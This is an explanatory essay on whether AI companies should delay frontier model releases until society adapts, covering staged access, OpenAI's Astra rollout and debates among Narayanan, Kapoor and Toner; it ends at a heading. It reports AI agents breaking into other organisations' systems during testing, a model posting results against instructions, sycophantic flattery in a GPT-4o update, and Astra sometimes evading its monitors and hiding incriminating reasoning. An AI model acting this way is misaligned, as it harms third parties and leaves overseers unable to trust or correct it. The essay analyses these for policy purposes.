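# Pacing AI releases: whether to wait for society to adapt, and what testing before release can show

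## What releasing an AI model involves and what it could wait for

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the large general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and largely decide for themselves when to release them. Releasing a model, also called "external deployment", means making it available outside the company that built it, to selected users or to everyone. Arguments about timing focus on frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached so far, because the world has had no chance to get used to what they can do. The dispute is over whether a company with a working frontier model should hold it until institutions and people can cope with it.

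Releasing an AI model takes weeks or months and involves several steps, some much easier to reverse than others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first outside users on 3 September 2026, went through most of these steps publicly.

### From training to open weights

Training starts with pretraining, in which a company uses a huge body of text to adjust the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). Further training then makes the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A company can undo nearly everything at this point, because it can stop the run or delete the weights. The exceptions are dangers that can arise even when the model has no customers. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, mentions models that take unplanned actions even in a controlled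 setting, models that deceive their testers, and adversaries skilled enough to steal the weights. An unfinished model may also behave worse than the version customers eventually get because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, it may not yet have completed its safety training.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research, whether or not the model is later released. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and it paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network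 access and stronger protection of the weights among those requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also began to require an evaluation of a model's behaviour before staff could use it. A company can quickly withdraw a model from its staff, but it can't so easily take back the code the model has written or the research it has sped up, some of which may already have gone into the next model.

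Testing overlaps with internal use and in principle changes nothing outside the company. After testing, many companies choose staged access, in which they open the model to chosen users first, or with some functions closed, and widen access later. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security users, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a smaller group of testers. Subscribers who had expected immediate access complained, and within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy rollout". A company can cut off any of these users or close a function again, but users keep whatever they have already made with the model or learned from it.

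General release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The weights stay on computers the company controls, so it can still add a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model, though by then other businesses may depend on it. The Frontier Model Forum considers this control an advantage because the developer can gather evidence about safety while keeping the option to intervene. It adds that this strategy helps mainly with risks that grow continuously, and much less with severe harm that comes without warning.

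The last possible step is to publish the weights. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and no company can recall them, because the copies are on other people's machines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that small teams with the weights can also cheaply strip out built-in protections. OpenAI has not published Astra's weights, but a model's weights can become public without the company intending it. Meta planned a limited release of its Llama model, giving the weights to researchers on request, and a week later they were online for everyone.

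### Proof, protection and readiness

People who call for delaying a release often fail to distinguish three things a company could wait for: evidence about the model, safeguards around it, and society's readiness for it.

Developers test whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or could attack a computer network on its own. Several companies have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model at that level,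 and began releasing it two days later. Crossing such a threshold therefore changes what a company must do before it proceeds, but doesn't rule out release.

To release a capable model, a developer mostly has to add safeguards, which are measures that limit harm from the model. These include training it to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring what it does, and checking who holds an account. With Astra, OpenAI trained the model to be harder to trick into forbidden answers, made refusals stricter for users it had flagged as risky, and added a monitor for unauthorised behaviour to all outside use that involves tools. Safeguards also burden honest users. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a virology filter, which might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists working on disease.

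Readiness is a property of the society into which a model is released. Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Because this definition holds the capability and its spread fixed, making a model refuse more requests or giving it to fewer people doesn't count as adaptation. Society can adapt by making harmful use harder or riskier for the person attempting it, making the attempt less likely to succeed, or repairing the damage afterwards. For attacks on power or water systems, their examples include better detection of intruders, networks for sharing information about attacks, and plans for rapid repair. They compare this to climate policy, where preparing for a hotter world is a separate task from cutting emissions.

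A model can be well tested and well safeguarded and still be released before society is ready for it. Suppose a company builds a model that finds flaws in software. Its testers measure the ability accurately, and its safeguards work: the model refuses to write attacks for strangers, and only vetted security teams can use it at full strength. Within a week, those teams report several thousand serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, some of whom are volunteers. A hospital's supplier takes months to approve each repair, and a water company can't update its control system without shutting down the plant. Meanwhile, attackers can study each released repair to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in systems that haven't been updated. The model and its safeguards worked as intended, but hospitals and water companies couldn't make repairs fast enough, and no test of the model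 would have revealed that. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the narrower kinds of capability test leave out infrastructure and protections beyond the AI developer's own.

The example also shows how waiting for readiness differs from waiting for a test result. A company can run its own tests, build its own safeguards and tell roughly when it has finished. But it doesn't control hospital suppliers, and there is no agreed measure of their readiness. Withholding the model wouldn't itself fix any flaws, and defenders need the model, or something like it, to find out what to repair. A delay helps society adapt only if somebody uses the time, which is one reason companies give defenders access first.

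### Pacing release and pacing development

Pacing release means withholding an existing model from outsiders. Pacing development means delaying the training of new models, or limiting how a company uses its existing models to build their successors. News reports tend to call both a slowdown, and companies did both in the autumn of 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a version that had become more persistent at finishing tasks but, in the words of the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, OpenAI had also paced development by pausing the training of its most advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic announced both kinds of measures on 30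 November: it paused the general release of new frontier models, moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any newly trained model in research on future ones.

Each kind of restraint leaves some dangers untouched. If a company delays only the release, its staff can keep using the model, perhaps to build the next one, and the gap widens between what the company has and what outsiders have seen. When the company does release a model, the public may have to adjust to two generations of progress at once. Delaying release also does not prevent a model from escaping its test environment or a thief from copying its weights. If a company slows only its training, the effects of models already released continue.

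Thresholds can govern either the deployment of a model or further development. Most company frameworks have used them mainly as a condition for deployment. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they progress past each successive threshold, whether or not they mean to release the result.

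### Capability, diffusion and impact

Much of the disagreement over delay is about which speed matters. Bernardi and colleagues describe a series of steps that leads to harm. Someone develops a capability, and it becomes available to various users. One of them uses it in a way that could do damage. This leads to an initial harm, which then has wider effects. In their example, a criminal uses a new model to write convincing fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into its systems, and sells what he finds to a foreign state. Developing a new model completes only the first step. Each later step takes its own amount of time and gives people a chance to intervene.

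*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that the later steps are slow. It distinguishes invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (individuals taking up those products) and diffusion (whole societies doing so). Its main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked to suit electric motors. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If AI's effects arrive over decades, institutions have that long to respond, and the date of any one release matters less.

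But "diffusion" has two meanings here, and showing that it is slow in one sense doesn't settle the matter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it means use that has become part of how people work. Bernardi and colleagues mean availability, which can spread fast. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate; two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. The evidence for slow adoption comes from firms that had to reorganise themselves before they gained anything. A criminal with a list of unrepaired flaws has much less to reorganise. It seems quite possible that harmful uses of some capabilities will spread as soon as those capabilities are available, while defences against them spread only as fast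 as institutions can adopt them, and the case for waiting rests largely on that gap.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases only when staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. The break-ins happened during testing, so later release dates alone would not have prevented them, and they shifted the argument from release towards development. In the same months, Astra crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, then examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier,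 and that much of the gain came from AI's own help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already compared political institutions that summer to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello, and governments had not sped up to match the faster pace of development.

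### Three positions and five questions

Views on pacing AI fall roughly into three camps. Some people want companies to release models early and in small steps, because users find faults and defences that no laboratory would, and because the technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to correct mistakes. Others would hold a dangerous model back, or give it only to defenders, until defences are in place. A third group thinks delaying release is not enough when the danger starts inside the company, so it wants slower development as well. Amodei now belongs to this group, though he rejects a complete stop. The camps overlap in practice. OpenAI, for example, released Astra in stages and paused training within the same month.

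They disagree on five questions. How much can testing before release show about what a model will do, or help people do, once it is public? Does society learn more by using a technology or by waiting and preparing? If one developer delays a release, how soon will another offer the same capability, and does anyone use the time in between? Can one company realistically wait while its rivals go ahead? And who should decide whether a model is ready, given that the company best placed to know also profits from releasing it?

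## The case for releasing early and learning from use

People who favour early release think a company can't learn most of what it needs to know about a model while only its own staff can use it. OpenAI's version of this policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models early and in small steps so that its developers and the public can learn from each one before the next arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose holding models back, but their reason is that they expect AI to change society slowly however fast the models improve. They would use that time to strengthen society's defences.

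### OpenAI's argument from gradual change

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued for releasing AI systems early and learning from their use. (It describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The company wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. It argued that a developer that worked in private for years and then released something very powerful might have only one chance to get it right. If the developer released weaker versions along the way, people could see what the systems did well and badly, the economy could adjust gradually, and governments could write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

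OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It also thought that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Three months later, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it suggested that developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. The early case for frequent releases therefore already allowed for slowing development, which was necessary because small steps don't make a transition gradual if they come too quickly.

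In 2025 OpenAI added a premise about how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture AGI as a single moment, when systems would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. If so, experience with today's systems would teach developers little about the one that matters, and the best they could do would be to practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which is why it claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

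Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. He argues that the company released GPT-2 gradually and was already following the iterative approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, iterative deployment originally included holding back the full model while people got used to a smaller one, and its history offers less support for quick general release than OpenAI's retelling implies. OpenAI itself allows that, if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might offer the model only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model.

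### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and its detailed account of what went wrong makes the case a good test of the theory. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. To update it, OpenAI had the model write responses, scored them with several "reward signals", and adjusted the model towards the responses that scored well. This time the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept the model from sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Users sometimes reward agreement, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

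The update did well on most of its tests. Automated evaluations of maths, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Only the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts, and some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable test results despite these impressions.

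OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI later described more serious faults as well, saying the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

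OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the statistics looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even small updates with their known limitations. It also learned that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI admitted in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

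This supports iterative deployment up to a point. Real use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update because the weights were still on its own computers. But the company could have found the problem without releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people, because its own testers had sensed that something was wrong and its researchers were already studying related behaviour. The A/B test, itself a small early release, was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A company learns from use only if it measures the right thing. This fault was also unusually easy to see. If the update had slowly made some users more dependent on the model, four days of complaints might not have revealed it.

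### What changed in 2026

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman expanded iterative deployment into a broader principle he called resilience. He wrote that society had to contend with each new level of capability and that no AI company could ensure a good outcome alone. He wanted, for example, medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He also said OpenAI might at times have to give users less power in exchange for more resilience.

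OpenAI gave some staff a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is true if "deployment" includes use by a small number of closely watched employees. The episode is good evidence for starting with a few users and keeping the ability to stop, but much weaker evidence for early public release, since OpenAI found and fixed these problems without releasing the model publicly.

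OpenAI continued to argue for wide access after the summer. In August Altman said of Astra that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be 'Generally Available'* (2026). In September the company released what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. On 29 September, a day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched another model and a set of always-on agents, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Altman described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as part of a learning process and said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026).

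Altman's view of development changed more. In 2023 he criticised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. By July 2026 he was saying that AI might have to slow down so that society could prepare, Inc. Russia reported. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's proposal for safeguards at each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor what a model does. The proposal built on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me".

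The events of 2026 left OpenAI's argument for release mostly intact, but they turned the slowdown it had mentioned in 2023 into a proposal under active discussion. The two can be combined if developers learn from use below a threshold and have to prove that a system is safe before they go beyond it. But requiring that proof means accepting that release is the wrong way to find out whether some systems are safe.

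### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI companies learning anything from their releases. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the slow electrification of factories as only one of its reasons for expecting AI's effects to arrive gradually.

In high-stakes work, much of the delay in adopting AI comes from safety concerns. One example is a tool from the health software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what doctors had already noticed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely put large numbers of unproven cars on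 the road to gather data. Even in ordinary offices, much of what people know about their work is unwritten, and each industry has to find out where a model helps. OpenAI accepts some of this, predicting in *AI progress and recommendations* that daily life will "still feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

Since the risks of a technology are hard to establish before people use it, Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments can act now, before harm happens, by building early-warning systems, requiring companies to report failures, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage competition and open-weight models. They acknowledge that these two measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control,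 so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, though they doubt that the idea of superintelligence is coherent.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, opposes nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing model builders or banning open weights. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. If everyone has to rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper also argues that the model is a poor place to stop misuse. A marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them, but a mail filter or browser can catch the fraud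 when it reaches its target.

### Misuse and emergency powers

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. Instead of relying on slow adoption, their case on misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

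Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find security flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Defenders gained from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems. But finding flaws faster doesn't speed up repairs, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage. For biological weapons, they favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs far more than information.

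Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think restrictions would delay the spread of similar capabilities by a few months at most.

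They grant that evaluations before release, done well, could help by giving defenders more time to prepare. They mainly object to relying on restriction, because the damage will be worse if it fails and nobody has built other defenses. But they also acknowledge that the US government is bad at building resilience, and hasn't taken concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support. I don't think this defeats their policy, but it does weaken it as an argument against a short delay, because a company can postpone a release this week, while a hospital may wait years for the money to secure its computers.

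### What a delay costs

While a company holds back a useful model, the people it would have helped go without. A patient might have understood a diagnosis sooner, or a small business might have avoided paying for work that the model could do. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who suffered them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restrictions meant to stop a few bad actors can cut off beneficial access for the general public. Those who lose access include people defending against attacks, while a determined attacker may train their own model.

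How much people lose when a release is delayed depends on what they can use in the meantime. If a new model would save each of a million people one hour a week compared with the model they already have, a 13-week delay would lose them 13 million hours. If the new model is only slightly better, the loss could be close to zero. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still use Astra, and the next day they got GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price for developers. Customers lost whatever advantage GPT-6.1 Astra had over those two models.

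Nobody can make this calculation reliably for society as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits people forgo when policy restricts AI, and they are equally sceptical of attempts to put a probability on catastrophe. Their theory also suggests that a short delay may do little harm. If businesses take years to reorganise around AI, a firm still learning to use last year's model loses little when the next one arrives three months late. The case against delay is strongest when restrictions are long or permanent, or when people could benefit immediately, as security teams could.

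### Where the case is weakest

Learning from mistakes works best when someone can undo them. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't recall open weights or an engineered virus. Even harmless information is hard to take back. During the internal trial that OpenAI described in July, its model posted a research result on a public site against instructions. Staff quickly took the post down, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. If the post had explained how to make a weapon, removing it quickly would have achieved very little. When a harm can't be undone, a developer needs good evidence or working defences before release, because a single mistake may be enough to cause it.

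The argument is also weaker when the people who bear the risk aren't the people who use the model. A ChatGPT user who dislikes flattery can complain or leave, but the target of an AI-written fraud can't avoid it by cancelling an account, and the hospital patients in the sepsis example didn't choose the software. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hadn't agreed to take part when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. User ratings won't reveal these harms, and a company may have little reason to look for them if they fall on somebody else. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the general problem, saying that industries from meatpacking to aviation cut corners on safety when they could pass the costs on to others, and that regulation stopped them. So their view doesn't support leaving such releases entirely to the companies.

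Finally, people need time to learn from one release before the next. Between 3 September and 4 November 2026, OpenAI released Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, a version of GPT-6 for all ChatGPT users, GPT-6.1 Terra and a new image generator, according to the company's list of releases and its Astra announcement. Several of these were cheaper or faster versions of existing technology, and a fault like GPT-4o's can show up in a weekend. But if students' writing gets worse, or people come to depend on a model for company, it may take months to notice and longer to work out which model was responsible. By then most people will be using a different one. Legislators are even slower. Altman wrote in his essay *Three Observations* that OpenAI launches products "early and often" partly to give society and the technology time to evolve together. Launching often can use up the extra time that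 launching early gives people. In his 2026 principles, Altman wrote that the process "requires time" but didn't specify how much.

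## The case for holding models back until defences are ready

Altman didn't say how much time society needs to adjust to a new capability, and people who would hold dangerous models back ask how long society will have before the capability reaches everyone. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that permanent restriction would fail. But she thinks a temporary delay is worthwhile if people use it to prepare.

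### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it quickly becomes cheaper. Often, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

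A policy aimed at the frontier therefore only has to cover a few enormous computing clusters, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, has to cover more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

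Toner was answering a paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards. She accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them, but not that indefinite restriction is the only way to manage the danger.

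Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use this time to help power and water companies rework their security, or to stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Software companies could build the newest AI into defensive products before attackers have anything similar. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and Toner doubts defenders can rely on always having a better model than attackers.

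Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing the date when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports the existing practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by recognising the danger sooner, for example by running trials of uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they already had. If a trial reveals a danger in March instead of September, defenders gain six months without anyone withholding anything. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

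This is a stronger argument for delaying open weights than for delaying a closed model. Customers who use a well-guarded model on OpenAI's computers don't get its full capability, so giving them access need not shorten the buffer. Delaying their access makes sense if they could get round the safeguards, or if rivals could use the model's answers to train their own models.

Toner explicitly leaves out loss of control, the danger that AI systems themselves act against people. Societies have long experience of technologies that put stronger tools in bad hands, but none of machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Better defences at a hospital, for example, don't help if the harm begins inside the AI company before release. She doesn't guarantee that adaptation would work against misuse either. Several new threats might arrive within a few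 years, or someone might discover a technique that turns models people have already downloaded into far better hackers, which would leave hardly any buffer.

### Finding defences along the chain of harm

Toner says that she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and that her lists of defences are only a sketch. Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find defences, based on the chain of events that leads from a capability to harm. Holding back a model acts on the early part of that chain, while adaptation acts on the rest through what they call avoidance (preventing or deterring the harmful use), defence (preventing the use from causing the initial harm) and remedy (limiting the damage that follows).

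Their example of an arms manufacturer whose staff receive fraudulent emails written with AI shows all three. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter criminals. If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and automatic warnings lower the chance that someone falls for them. The company can also restrict its most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. A criminal may still get in and sell the documents to a foreign state. The company can prepare for this by keeping false documents on its servers, so that the buyer can't tell which designs are real. Designs are also often hard to use without the unwritten knowledge of the engineers who made them, so a government could discourage those engineers from going to work for the buyer.

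These measures take different amounts of time. A firm can train its staff in a few weeks, but restricting access to files across a large organisation might take a year. The false documents are a remedy, but they help only if the company plants them before the theft. Anyone who proposes a three-month delay should therefore be able to say which defences will be in place by the end of it.

Bernardi and colleagues, unlike Toner, also apply their method to one kind of loss of control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Regulators could bar AI from certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for high-stakes decisions, and remove systems that turn out to be harmful. These defences depend on institutions still being able to take power back, so they work poorly against a model that escapes its developer.

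Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks. Developers' test results help, as do reports of large training runs, data on how people use a model, and records of incidents.
2. Find possible responses and compare their cost, their effectiveness and the useful activity they would obstruct. Sometimes this means inventing something, as engineers invented airbags.
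3. Put the chosen responses into practice, measure whether they work, and start again.

The cycle can begin before a threat arrives. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. But societies are often slow to act even when they know what to do. They took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination, and they recommend staged release to give society more time for the third step. Staged release helps with the first step too, because a small group of users produces evidence about how people will use a model, which is also part of the case for learning by use.

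### Staged access and GPT-6 Astra

A developer that releases a model in stages has to decide who gets access first, what to withhold from everyone else, what to monitor and when to widen access. OpenAI described most of these decisions in detail for Astra, but said very little about when it would widen access.

On 10 August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back Astra, it gave defenders a less restricted version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave a reason close to Toner's, that attackers would soon have similar abilities, so trusted defenders needed them first.

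The same announcement split the Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that normally screen security-related requests, so that defenders can analyse malicious software or check repairs without constant interruptions. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining several flaws into one working attack. Admission to Blue made almost no difference for the most dangerous work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

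Approval isn't automatic, and applicants have to prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements. From 1 September OpenAI also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. OpenAI says in its guide for applicants that individuals must be at least 18 and that it considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

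On 1 September OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and critical infrastructure companies that OpenAI declined to name. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users in the wider release that began two days later could ask Astra for defensive help, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

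OpenAI monitors both the people using Astra and the model itself. It watches longer stretches of activity from high-risk users to catch attacks spread over several conversations. The monitor for unauthorised behaviour checks the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a task. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

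A staged release depends on the company noticing trouble among the first users before it admits more, but the monitoring can miss it. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall, so early access may still have been reasonable. But a first month with no detected problems would be weaker evidence of safety than for earlier models.

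OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue members would get Astra's advanced security functions after the alpha testers, but it gave no date and named no condition that would trigger the change. It said it expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that it would keep adjusting them. This suggests that wider access in this staged release depended on safeguards (how well OpenAI's filters worked) rather than on readiness (whether hospitals and water companies had repaired their systems).

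Defenders did use some of the time. On 5 November OpenAI opened a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI officials said it had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). The site also relayed press reports on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, all since patched, while TechCrunch more cautiously described patches for 948 "potential issues". The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per issue. OpenAI can afford that as a public service, but a criminal group with an equally good model could afford it too.

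### GPT-2 in 2019

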